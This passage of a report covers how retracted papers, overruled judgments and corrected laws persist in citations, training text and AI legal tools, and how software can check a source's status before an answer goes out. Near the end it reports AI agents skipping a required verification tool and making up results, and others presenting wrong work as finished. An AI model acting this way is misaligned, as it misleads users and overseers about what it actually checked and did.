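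Citations after retraction are common but very unevenly distributed. Gracia found that 212 of 397 randomly chosen retracted papers (53%) had been cited at least once a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 in total.

The Tesseract Academy counted 43,683 citations to the most-cited retracted works dated after their retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had 1,171 of them. Many of those are probably warnings, because an earlier study listed by Hsiao and Schneider found that 72% of citations to Wakefield's paper from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. The PREDIMED paper had the most citations after retraction, with 1,251. Some of these may have been meant for the replacement paper, which has a similar title.

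Citations made before a retraction are also a problem. In the Tesseract Academy's count, they made up about 71% of the citations with known dates. The citing authors couldn't have known about the retraction, but any conclusions they based on the retracted paper are now just as doubtful.

### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and its meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise trials count for more. Suppose a review pools five trials of a painkiller, with these invented results:

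| Trial | Change in pain compared with placebo, in points | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | +0.3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D | −0.7 | 0.5 | 4 |
| E, later retracted | −2.1 | 0.25 | 16 |

The pooled estimate is the sum of each result times its weight, divided by the total weight. With all five trials, that is −38.4 ÷ 32, or −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.55 to −0.85. Without trial E, it is −4.8 ÷ 16, or −0.3 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.19. An assistant that cites the review would report a clear benefit, although the four remaining trials are compatible with no effect.

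The reference list doesn't show how much the result depends on trial E. If E had also found −0.3 points, removing it would widen the interval but leave the estimate unchanged. The result also depends on the statistical model. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, would have given an estimate of −0.7 points with an interval from −1.7 to 0.3, so a review that used it would not have reported a clear benefit even with all five trials.

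Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this recalculation on real meta-analyses in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They started from 1,330 retracted trials, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them, and recomputed 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. Removing these trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and at least one of the two in 20.6%. Results changed more often in small meta-analyses. The team removed trials retracted for any reason, so some of the discarded results may have been sound.

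A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found somewhat less change in reviews published in leading medical journals. According to CRESS, the French research centre behind the study, removing the retracted studies changed statistical significance in 11% of 166 meta-analyses, and the new estimate stayed within the original confidence interval in 96%. In 14% of the 50 reviews, removing them would have altered the clinical meaning of a finding in the abstract, which may be the only part an AI assistant retrieves.

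Earlier studies disagreed more widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* (2023) describes one study in which removing retracted data from meta-analyses made no significant difference, and another in which it changed more than half of 22 meta-analyses. The recent figures lie between these results and are more convincing because they come from a much larger sample. Most meta-analyses that include a retracted trial seem to keep their direction and significance, but the exceptions are too common to ignore.

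These percentages apply only to reviews already known to include retracted work, and such reviews are rare. In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, Tang and Cai (2025) searched 200,000 life sciences reviews for retracted paper-mill articles and found that 299 (0.15%) had used one as evidence. Their count excludes articles retracted for other reasons and paper-mill articles that nobody has caught.

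*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction. Direct warnings help a little. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers notified authors that 88 of their articles cited retracted papers. Authors replied about 44 of the articles and took corrective action on 11.

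Checking the included trials for retractions before publishing a review would catch only some cases. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 38% of the reviews were published after the first retraction among their trials, so a check could have found it. The other 62% were published before any of their trials had been retracted, so only a later check could reveal the problem.

Invalid findings can also reach clinical guidelines, which often rely on reviews. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews with substantially changed results and 157 guideline documents that drew on them, but not every guideline used the affected result. In one review of drugs for nausea after surgery, 16 of the 19 trials in a comparison were later retracted. Patients had 36% more nausea on droperidol than on granisetron when those trials were included, but there was no clear difference without them. A 2014 guideline cited the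 review but did not use that comparison.

### Wikipedia articles

Assistants often retrieve Wikipedia articles, which have no DOI to look up when checking the cited source. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 608 of them (51.5%) before the retraction and another 237 (20.1%) afterwards without a warning in the text. The study classifies both groups as problematic, although the first group was unobjectionable when added. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of these 845 citations and added a warning in the text to 103. The other 278, about a third, remained in place without a warning.

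The median delay mentioned earlier, 1,344 days, differed widely between subjects. It was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days, about five years, in the health sciences, where a mistake could do more harm. Citations also took longer to fix when the cited paper had more academic citations.

The program RetractionBot adds warnings to Wikipedia's reference lists. In one study, editors fixed flagged citations at 2.3 times the rate of unflagged ones, after adjusting for several other differences between them. The study didn't count the bot's warnings as corrections, because people who read only the main text won't see them. An AI system that retrieves only a passage from the main text will miss them too.

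### Ordinary research papers

Retracted findings clearly spread to the papers that cite them directly, but there is less evidence that they spread further. Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, followed the case of a 2012 *Nature* paper, which reported that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents a form of cell death. The journal retracted the paper in February 2014, after other groups failed to reproduce the result. By March 2015, 57 papers had cited it directly, and only two showed any awareness of the problem. About half were review articles, and all but one of those presented the finding as fact.

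Van der Vet and Nijveen then followed every chain of citations from the *Nature* paper to its end and reached 1,626 papers, up from 187 a year earlier. Further along the chains, they found ten papers on the same subject and read them all. None repeated the retracted result. This is reassuring, but it is a single case observed for about two years, and nearly two-thirds of the papers in the network had no citations yet. Two later studies also suggested that the original finding might be right.

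Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that examined 161 papers two citation steps away from a retracted clinical trial. Of these, 23 (14%) relied on information from the trial without citing it. A program that searched the reference lists of those 23 papers for retracted work would not have found the trial.

Huang and colleagues report that the harm from retracted papers grows with distance, up to six citations away. However, they measure harm as a shortfall in citations, not as false findings. They compare each paper's citations with the average for similar papers in the same journal. A few heavily cited papers pull that average up, so a typical paper falls below it whether or not it is linked to retracted work. The result is therefore poor evidence that errors spread that far.

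### The Feet of Clay detector

The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector* automates the first step of such a search. It lists articles that cite at least one retracted, removed or withdrawn work, and also covers references that are under an expression of concern or flagged by the screener's other detectors. Users can report false positives and are asked to post confirmed cases on PubPeer. Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist behind the detector, has commented on more than 1,700 of these articles to prompt readers to reassess them.

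The detector's page says in one place that the listed articles "may be unreliable" and in another that they are "likely to be unreliable". The first wording is safer, because an article can cite a retracted paper without relying on it. Of the 512 reviews that Tang and Cai found citing retracted paper-mill articles, only 299 (58%) had used one as evidence. In Gracia's small sample of 24 confirmed late citations, 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* notes that authors may cite a retracted study to explain why they left it out.

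Finding out whether a review depends on a retracted study takes more work. According to Bero (2025), in *Systematic reviews and retractions*, Cochrane asks whether the review included the study, how much the study contributed, and whether repeating the analysis without it changes the result or makes the evidence less certain. Bero expects disagreement over how large a change should count, and notes that the procedure doesn't distinguish between reasons for retraction.

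Even recalculating a meta-analysis requires data that its reference list doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues trained 60 student volunteers to extract the figures, and still couldn't exactly reproduce 193 of the 4,095 meta-analyses they tried.

### Do links to retracted papers predict retractions?

A system could distrust every paper that cites retracted work, without investigating further, if such citations were a strong sign of trouble. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, November 2026) tested this on 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023. It counted each paper's references to work retracted by the end of January 2024, then checked which of the papers were retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. The cutoff prevents later retractions from influencing the prediction.

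| Retracted papers cited | Number of papers | Share later retracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,277,289 | 0.035% |
| One | 187,735 | 0.27% |
| Two | 23,200 | 0.51% |
| Three or four | 6,175 | 0.83% |
| Five or more | 1,451 | 0.76% |

Part of the difference arises because retractions cluster in certain journals. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of a later retraction. The link is therefore real, but it is a weak reason to distrust any particular paper. Journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84% of all the retracted papers had cited no retracted work.

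Many of the false alarms were reviews, which journals almost never retract. Reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, and leaving them out raised the number of later retractions in the top 1,000 from 9 to 22. Mohasel Arjomandi recommends excluding reviews when predicting retractions, but an AI system concerned with indirect reliance would be mistaken to do so. Journals leave reviews standing even when their pooled results include retracted trials, so the absence of a retraction is weak evidence that a review's conclusion still holds. For the same reason, the 0.9% doesn't measure how many of the flagged papers rely on invalid findings.

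### How far to follow the citations

Following the citations one step would flag 218,561 of these papers, or 2.1%. Journals later retracted 683 of them, about one in 320. Following citations further would quickly flag too many papers to be useful. A typical paper in the study had 34 references. If each has a 2.1% chance of citing retracted work, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.979³⁴, or about 51%. Two steps would therefore flag roughly half of the literature, and three steps nearly all of it. The true share at two steps is probably lower because citations of retracted work cluster, but it would still be far too high.

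Following only the citations that supply evidence makes more sense. For a meta-analysis, that means checking only the trials it pooled. For a guideline, it means going two steps, from the recommendation to the review behind it and then to the trials in that review. For an ordinary paper, one step is usually enough, to the references that support the claim in the answer.

Even a check limited to reviews would raise many false alarms if it flagged every review with a retracted work in its reference list. If 58% of flagged reviews had used the retracted work as evidence, as Tang and Cai found, and removing it would change the clinical meaning of the abstract in 14% of those, as in the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, only about one flag in twelve would point to a seriously misleading abstract. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different samples. A flag is a good reason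 to look for a newer review or rerun the analysis, but discarding every flagged review would lose a lot of sound evidence.

The system also needs the reference lists, which text collections often lack. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, the collection of scientific training text, and found a reference section in only three. Citation databases can fill some of the gap, but they depend on publishers supplying the references, and Mohasel Arjomandi couldn't match 17% of retracted papers to the citation database used in the study. Registry errors would also cause false alarms, since wrongly marking one sound trial as retracted would flag every review that includes it.

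## Overruled judgments, corrected laws and standards errata

Scientific registries are incomplete and few AI tools make full use of them, so it is hard to tell how much better records alone would help. Law is a useful comparison because legal publishers have long paid editors to track which judgments still stand. The EU and the editors of Internet standards also publish official corrections to their own texts.

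### How a citator works

In 1873 Frank Shepard, a salesman for a Chicago legal publisher, began printing gummed labels for lawyers to paste into the margins of their case reports. According to the Tesseract Academy, each label listed the later judgments that had cited a case, with a letter code for whether they had overruled, criticised, modified or applied it. A database that does this is called a citator. Two of the leading ones are Shepard's, now owned by LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters's research service Westlaw.

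Lawyers look up a case in a citator before they cite it. For each entry, an editor has read a later judgment and labelled how it treated the earlier case. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) lists 16 such labels. The later court may have overruled the case, so that nobody should follow it as precedent, or criticised its reasoning. It may also have "distinguished" the case, or found that it doesn't apply to a different set of facts. The citator sums up the labels in a coloured flag.

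A red flag on Westlaw means at least one point of law in the case no longer holds, but the other points may be unaffected. A research guide from Vanderbilt University tells lawyers to read the later judgment, since it may concern a different issue from the one they are citing the case for.

### How often citators disagree

Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite in *Law Library Journal* in 2018. He started with 73 decisions that a US federal appeals court published in January 1984, according to the *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* from Filevine, a competitor. For these decisions, he found 357 citing relationships (an earlier case paired with a later one that cites it) that at least one citator had labelled negative. He then read the later judgments.

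According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, all three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%). They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Judged against Hellyer's own reading, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds.

The 15% figure has the same weakness as the agreement figures for scientific registries. Hellyer included only relationships that at least one citator had flagged, so a single false alarm counts as a disagreement. The cases that citators missed were also mostly unpublished decisions, which matter less to lawyers. But some errors were serious. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases. Every citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three.

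Most of the problems came from the editors' judgement, whereas scientific registries mainly fail at collecting and linking notices. A retraction notice is labelled as such, but a judge may undermine an earlier case without using the word "overrule", and two competent editors may disagree about whether the judge "criticised" or "questioned" it.

No newer independent comparison seems to exist. LexisNexis' *Shepard's comparison study* reports that Shepard's put a signal on 98.7% of 1,000 cases, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. This doesn't show which is more accurate, because Shepard's also marks positive treatment, and a case without a KeyCite flag may have no negative history. The non-profit Free Law Project is building an open citator, with people labelling the cases by hand (*Citator Annotation Updates*, 2025).

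AI models have had mixed results doing the editors' job. Demir and Canbaz gave four models the relevant paragraphs for 239 of Hellyer's relationships and asked them to sort each into one of five broad categories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. Gemini recognised 70% of the relationships in which the earlier case had lost its force.

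Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested models on Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overrule an earlier case. Given the full opinion, GPT-5 correctly named every overruled case in 71% of 236 tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 73%. When the question named the overruled case and asked only whether the opinion had overruled it, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times. Newer models may do better, but the results are another reason to tell a model whether a case has been overruled rather than rely on it to work that out from the opinion.

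### AI tools built on legal databases

In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether AI tools with access to this material give reliable answers (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They wrote 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and put them to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Seventy of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases or new developments. The team read every answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

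Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Westlaw's tool could retrieve KeyCite markers as well as cases, so a lack of status records does not fully explain its errors.

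Only some of these errors involved outdated law. Magesh and colleagues found that an inapplicable authority contributed to 23% to 38% of each tool's hallucinations, which is roughly 6% to 8% of all answers. That category also includes cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction, so the share of answers that relied on overruled cases was probably smaller.

The individual failures resemble those of scientific assistants. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the judgment that had overturned it. A status check on *Lopez* would have found nothing wrong. In a trial question outside the main results, Lexis+ AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that still stood and had a positive Shepard's symbol, but that case was describing one that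 had been overturned. Readers encounter the vinegar trial through a meta-analysis in the same way.

Ask Practical Law AI gave the same outdated standard and cited three articles that all discuss the standard's reversal, one of them in its title. The model may not have received the passages that mention the reversal.

Westlaw's tool had a less obvious fault, sometimes stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer, and left out any case with a red flag. In one answer about the powers of courts of equity, an uncited sentence matched a Missouri judgment that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. If their explanation is right, the status check removed the citation that would have let a lawyer discover that the case had been overruled. A scientific assistant that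 removes retracted papers from its reference list but not from the model's context could have the same fault.

### Newer tests and the vendors' claims

Both companies disputed the results and have since released new products. LexisNexis' *Legal AI for research and legal strategy* describes Shepard's verification as built into its current assistant, Lexis+ with Protégé. Thomson Reuters advertises that its assistant, CoCounsel, gives answers grounded in Westlaw. The company's *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* calls a citator "your best protection against hallucinations".

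That claim goes too far, because a citator can't reveal that an answer misquotes a sound case. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. In October another federal court reviewed filings that contained unchecked propositions from a Westlaw AI tool, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Neither case shows how often the current tools make errors.

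The newer tests measure other things. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI asked three legal AI products and ChatGPT 210 research questions. The four products scored 79% to 81% for accuracy, and lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. The reference answers came from government lawyers, who had missed some laws. Afane and colleagues corrected for these omissions only when scoring their own research tool, so the commercial scores may be somewhat too low.

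A third test, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), measured how well AI can find citation errors planted in legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of them. The five kinds of error included invented cases and altered quotations, but not citations to cases that a court has since overruled. There seems to be no public figure for how often today's legal tools present overruled law as still valid.

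### Corrected laws and standards in training data

The EU publishes corrections to its laws, called corrigenda, in its Official Journal. The original publication stays unchanged, while consolidated versions on the EUR-Lex website include the corrections. Since the EU issues both the laws and the corrigenda, nobody has to collect corrections from thousands of publishers.

Official corrections to EU laws are mostly missing from EurlexResources, a collection of legal training text that holds the laws as first published. Gracia searched it for 2,082 passages that the EU had later corrected and found the erroneous version in 1,989 cases (95.5%). Gracia also found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked.

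Many of the errors are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Excluding changes of scope, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. In one of the clearer cases, the French text of Directive 2002/15/EC had required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two.

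Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to one version of the text, and 57 of those (45%) gave the superseded version. Random guessing between the two versions would give about 50%, so the result doesn't show that the models had learned the wrong text. In a separate comparison, a model trained on legal text did not prefer the erroneous passages more often than the general model it was built from. Only one of the 295 answers included an admission of not knowing, which may be more telling. As described earlier, the larger models nearly always chose correctly once they saw both versions with labels.

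*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI answers about Indian contract law. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI correctly answered 80% to 100% of questions on basic, long-settled topics, but only 50% to 70% of the ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison.

Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, whose editors keep a public list of reported errors and mark some as verified. Gracia looked for 2,321 verified errors in a sample of web text used for training, and found 60 of them (2.6%) copied on pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the error. In one, RFC 1534 gives a code used in assigning network addresses as 51 instead of 53. The count is a minimum, because the sample was only about 1/150 of the English collection. Measuring from the editors'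 last update to each erratum, instead of from the original report, leaves only two of the 60, mostly because the editors updated many entries during a 2019 migration.

Gracia's study relied on one AI model, Claude, for its readings and judgements. A law student reviewed the legal examples, but a planned review by a lawyer didn't take place. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the problem, having co-founded Loxyn, which develops enterprise knowledge tools and the study's measuring instrument. The 95.5% figure comes mainly from text matching, so it is more dependable than the severity ratings. But the first version of the matching rule failed its check, and Gracia changed it after seeing the results. The figure also covers only corrections to a single language version, in French, Italian or English.

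### What carries over to science

Lawyers pay for citators because relying on an overturned case can lose them a lawsuit or lead to a malpractice claim. Science has no comparable market. According to the Tesseract Academy, Crossref agreed to pay $175,000 for the Retraction Watch Database and $120,000 a year after that. The Academy also points out that one company, RELX, owns both LexisNexis and the scientific publisher Elsevier. More money for editors would probably improve the scientific registries, especially for corrections, where someone has to judge how serious an error was, but Hellyer's results suggest that the registries would still need checking.

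Law also has a settled order of authority. When a state's highest court overrules a judgment on state law, the lower courts in that state must follow that decision. No journal can overrule another journal's papers, and a failed replication doesn't cancel the original study. A scientific citator could record that a later study contradicts an earlier one, but readers would still have to decide which to believe. Models can still get the legal order wrong. Westlaw's tool gave Magesh and colleagues an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible.

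*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that amendments to statutes fit well into a database as dated events, but that recording changes in how courts interpret a law remains an open problem. Retractions are also dated events, so they can be recorded in the same way. A finding that later studies have gradually undermined is more like a reinterpreted law, and no retraction registry will list it.

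A retraction covers a whole paper, so software can apply it more easily than an overruling on a single point of law, but it is less precise. EU corrigenda are the most precise of the three because they give the exact words to replace. Journals could make corrections similarly precise by registering which passage or table changed, and an assistant could then check whether a correction affects its answer.

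Unlike fabricated data, overruled and repealed law remains correct for some questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai court cases, found that current law is the wrong default for disputes about past events. Scores fell by 0.79 points on the benchmark's scale when models missed a repealed provision, about three times as much as when they read an amended version. A similar but narrower exception applies to retracted research. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) points out that a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent has to consider the medical knowledge of the time. If the doctor relied on a clinical trial that a journal has since retracted, the court needs to see that trial, and couldn't find it in an index that had deleted it.

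## Ways to build a status check into an answering system

If an index deletes retracted papers, a court that needs to examine a retracted trial won't find it there. Software can leave the paper in the index and check its status when a search returns it, when the model reads it, or when the answer is finished. It can also check again weeks later, after someone has saved the answer.

### Where to put the check

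A developer can filter an index by downloading the Retraction Watch file, keeping the entries marked as retractions, and deleting from the index every paper whose DOI is in the file's column for original papers. This adds no delay to answers, and no later step can lose a warning, because the model never receives the paper. But a paper retracted after the last rebuild stays in the index, and a wrong entry in the file removes a sound paper without anyone noticing. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the documentation for the file, the DOI column for original papers is blank or contains the word "unavailable" when a paper has no DOI. A program that treats two blank fields as a match could therefore delete every document whose own DOI field is blank.

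A lookup at retrieval happens after the search and before the model starts writing. If the search returns twenty papers, the software can check them all in one request. GetFTR's *Retraction & updates* describes a service that accepts a list of DOIs and returns the changes that Crossref or Retraction Watch has recorded for them. The status is as current as the registry, but every answer depends on the registry being available. Papers without a DOI need a different check.

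Once the software has a source's status, it can attach that status and the text of the notice to the passage the model reads. The notice may let the model tell a duplicate from a fabricated study and explain to the reader what went wrong. However, some notices give no reason, and the model may ignore even a good notice. Tay therefore suggests using ordinary pattern matching, not the model, to mark the retracted works in the answer's citations.

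A registry tool that the model can call is more flexible than a fixed lookup of the search results. If a meta-analysis names the ten trials it pooled, the model can look up each trial, whereas the fixed lookup covers only the meta-analysis. But the model may never call the tool.

A check of the finished reference list covers every work the answer cites, including any that the model recalled from training. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that does this for researchers' manuscripts. The program compares each DOI with a stored copy of the Retraction Watch data. For references without an identifier, it scores possible matches by title, author, year and journal. A retracted reference gets a reliability score of 0, and an expression of concern multiplies the score by 0.3. The program also subtracts 0.15 for each retracted work in a cited paper's own bibliography, up to 0.30.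 That penalty is crude because a review loses points even if it cites a retracted trial only to explain why it excluded the trial.

By this stage the model has written the text. If the program just deletes a retracted reference, the claim stays in the answer without a source, which may be what happened with Westlaw's tool. The program needs to send the answer back to the model for rewriting instead.

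A system can also re-check old answers. It saves the DOI of every paper the model read, compares the list with the registry each working day, and notifies the user when a status changes. If an answer about vinegar had been saved in August 2025, the user could have been warned that autumn. The system should compare complete lists rather than fetch only entries dated since its last run, because publishers sometimes register a retraction under the wrong date. The warning may still come too late for someone who has already copied the answer into a report.

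### Required checks and optional ones

A registry tool is useful only if the model chooses to call it, and models sometimes skip tools they have been told to use. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a task with instructions to call a verification tool before going on. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and made up its results.

That is a single case, but a skipped check can be hard to detect from the answer alone. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) point out that you can't tell from the final result whether an agent followed the required procedure. Their 285 test tasks, based on written manuals, therefore include automatic checks of which tools the agent called and in what order. A developer could similarly check an answering system's logs for registry calls.

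Enforcing the check seems to help a great deal. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested four models on 13 computer-aided design tasks, three times each, and counted silent failures, where the agent presented a wrong result as finished. Models working in a single pass had 22 silent failures in 156 attempts. The count fell to 5 when the software made them verify their work with a tool, and to 4 in a setup with a separate checker. The comparison with retractions is loose, because design software can measure the part itself, while a registry lookup only returns what somebody recorded.

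*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) combines both approaches in an agent that searches the literature for how the magnetic moments in a material are arranged. The model can check at any time whether a paper has been retracted. Whether or not it does, ordinary code checks every cited paper before the answer goes out. If the answer cites an excluded paper, the code flags the citation and prompts the model once for a replacement. In 108 runs on 18 materials, the code never found a paper to exclude, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have repaired its answer properly.

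This combination is probably best. A program can easily check every paper the system retrieves or cites, and the check always runs. The optional tool can then be used for works mentioned in those papers, since someone has to judge which of them matter to the answer.

### Connectors that give models access to status records

Several products now give models a tool for checking a source's status. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets assistants call outside programs.

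ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools hosted by a lab at Harvard Medical School, includes one that looks up a DOI at Crossref and returns any retraction, correction or expression of concern, with the notice's DOI and date. *Retraction Tools* recommends running this check before citing any paper, because ToolUniverse's literature search tools return papers without their status. OpenCódice Research's *retractionwatch-mcp* (2026) says that existing connectors for arXiv, Semantic Scholar and Crossref also leave out this status. Its own connector has six tools, which can check a single DOI or a batch, list recent retractions, and search for an author's retracted work.

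Third Iron's *LibKey MCP* describes a connector for organisations that subscribe to the company's library service. The connector accepts a DOI or a PubMed identifier and reports retractions, expressions of concern and problematic journals. When it can't find a paper, it gives the model instructions, including when to suggest that a DOI is invented. Individual researchers can't currently use it.

Anthropic's connector to PubMed came out in October 2025, and its index updates daily, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector*. The security company PromptArmor lists the connector's seven tools, which search for articles, fetch metadata and full text, find related articles, match citations, convert identifiers and check copyright. None specifically checks retraction status. The metadata may include PubMed's label for retracted papers, but the listing doesn't show whether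 it does.

No independent evaluation of these connectors seems to exist. OpenCódice Research validated its connector on Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper. This confirms that the connection works, but it is a very easy test for an assistant because the retraction is so famous that many models could report it without looking anything up. A useful evaluation would include obscure retractions, a retraction notice, a reinstated paper, papers without DOIs and plenty of sound papers. It would also record how often the model called the tool, since the tool can't help if it isn't called.

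### A complete procedure

The procedure below combines a lookup at retrieval with a check of the finished answer. An ordinary program carries out every step except step 9.

1. Find the identifier. Take the DOI from the index or, for an uploaded PDF, from the text. Remove any web address or "doi:" in front of it, convert it to lower case, and confirm that it starts with "10." and contains a slash.
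   - No DOI: look for a PubMed identifier. If there is none, search the registries by title, first author and year, ignoring any "retracted" added to the title. Continue if exactly one record matches. Otherwise, set the status to "not checked" and go to step 8.
2. Resolve the identifier. Fetch its record and compare the DOI, title and year with the paper. If they belong to a different work, follow the "no DOI" branch.
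3. Query Crossref, the Retraction Watch file and, for biomedical papers, PubMed. Store each result separately as "change found", "no change found", "paper not covered" or "no reply".
   - No reply: try once more, then use the latest stored copy and note its date. If there is no stored copy, keep "no reply" as the result.
4. Separate the paper from its notice. In Crossref, "updated-by" means that another document changed this one, and "update-to" means that this document changes another. Keep notices as evidence, and look up the papers they name. If the paper and notice share a DOI, use the title and PubMed's labels to decide which one the system has.
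5. Sort the changes into retractions, removals, expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. Merge duplicate entries for the same notice. Treat an unfamiliar type as a conflict.
6. Combine the results.
   - Registries agree: use the most recent status, so that a reinstatement overrides an earlier retraction.
   - Registries conflict: fetch the notice. If it names this paper, accept the change. If no notice turns up, set the status to "disputed" and don't let any claim rest on this paper alone.
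   - No registry has a change: set the status to "no change found", never to "valid". If none of them covered the paper or replied, set it to "not checked".
7. Apply the rule for that status. If the rule excludes the paper as evidence, remove its passages from the context, keeping only its title, label and notice.
8. Write the label from a fixed template and attach it to every remaining passage from the paper.
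9. Let the model write the answer.
10. Verify the answer. Confirm that every cited work went through steps 1 to 8, that each required label appears beside its citation, and that no excluded paper supports a claim. If a test fails, return the answer to the model once with the fault named. If it fails again, insert the missing label, or delete the unsupported sentence along with its citation.
11. Save the identifiers, statuses and date for later re-checking.

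Step 3 uses more than one registry because each misses some changes. For example, *Retracted articles* (2026), by a user of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that the publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero, which relies on the Retraction Watch database, still didn't show the retraction around the end of March. OpenAlex is not on the list because it marks so many notices as retracted papers. It also allows only about 1,000 free requests a day, and the Tesseract Academy's study ran out of budget partway through.

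The publisher registers the link only with the notice, but Crossref adds a reverse link to the paper's record, so step 4 can start from the paper. ToolUniverse reads this reverse link, and its published code shows why step 5 needs care. The code recognises a retraction only by the exact words "retraction", "withdrawal" or "removal". If a paper's entry had the misspelling "retration", the code would set "is_retracted" to false, although the raw entry would still be in the output. It also has no category for reinstatements, so a reinstated paper would count as retracted for as long as the old entry remained.

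ToolUniverse handles missing replies well by returning an error, not a clean result, if Crossref times out or doesn't have the DOI. *PaperClaw* (2026), a system that helps write research papers, has separate labels for references it can't find and references whose status is unknown. Blocked pages need the same care, because a DOI may still be valid if it redirects to a publisher's site that blocks the checking program. *HALLMARK* (2026), which covers programs that verify citations, describes one that treats a DOI as missing only if the central DOI service rejects it.

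A lookup that works but finds no retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. According to the instructions for a citation checker listed on Glama, a directory of AI connectors, a clean result means "no known signal found". Models may read more into it than that. In another *AgentAbstain* task, agents had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location data that was physically impossible. Some used a tool that checked only whether the times matched, accepted its approval and reported full confidence. None of the eleven models pointed out the impossibility. A model that receives "no retraction found" could similarly conclude that a paper is sound, so the label needs to state what the program checked and when.

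| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| Retracted | The journal retracted this paper on [date]. Reason given: [reason]. |
| Expression of concern | The journal issued a warning about this paper on [date]. |
| Registries conflict | [Registry A] lists this paper as retracted, but [Registry B] does not. |
| No change found | No retraction or warning found in [registries] on [date]. |
| No identifier or no reply | The status of this paper could not be checked. |

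The labels are sentences because models respond far better to a plain statement than to a score or a raw record. To keep answers readable, the program could put the "no change found" label once, at the end of the reference list, and each of the other labels beside the citation it applies to.

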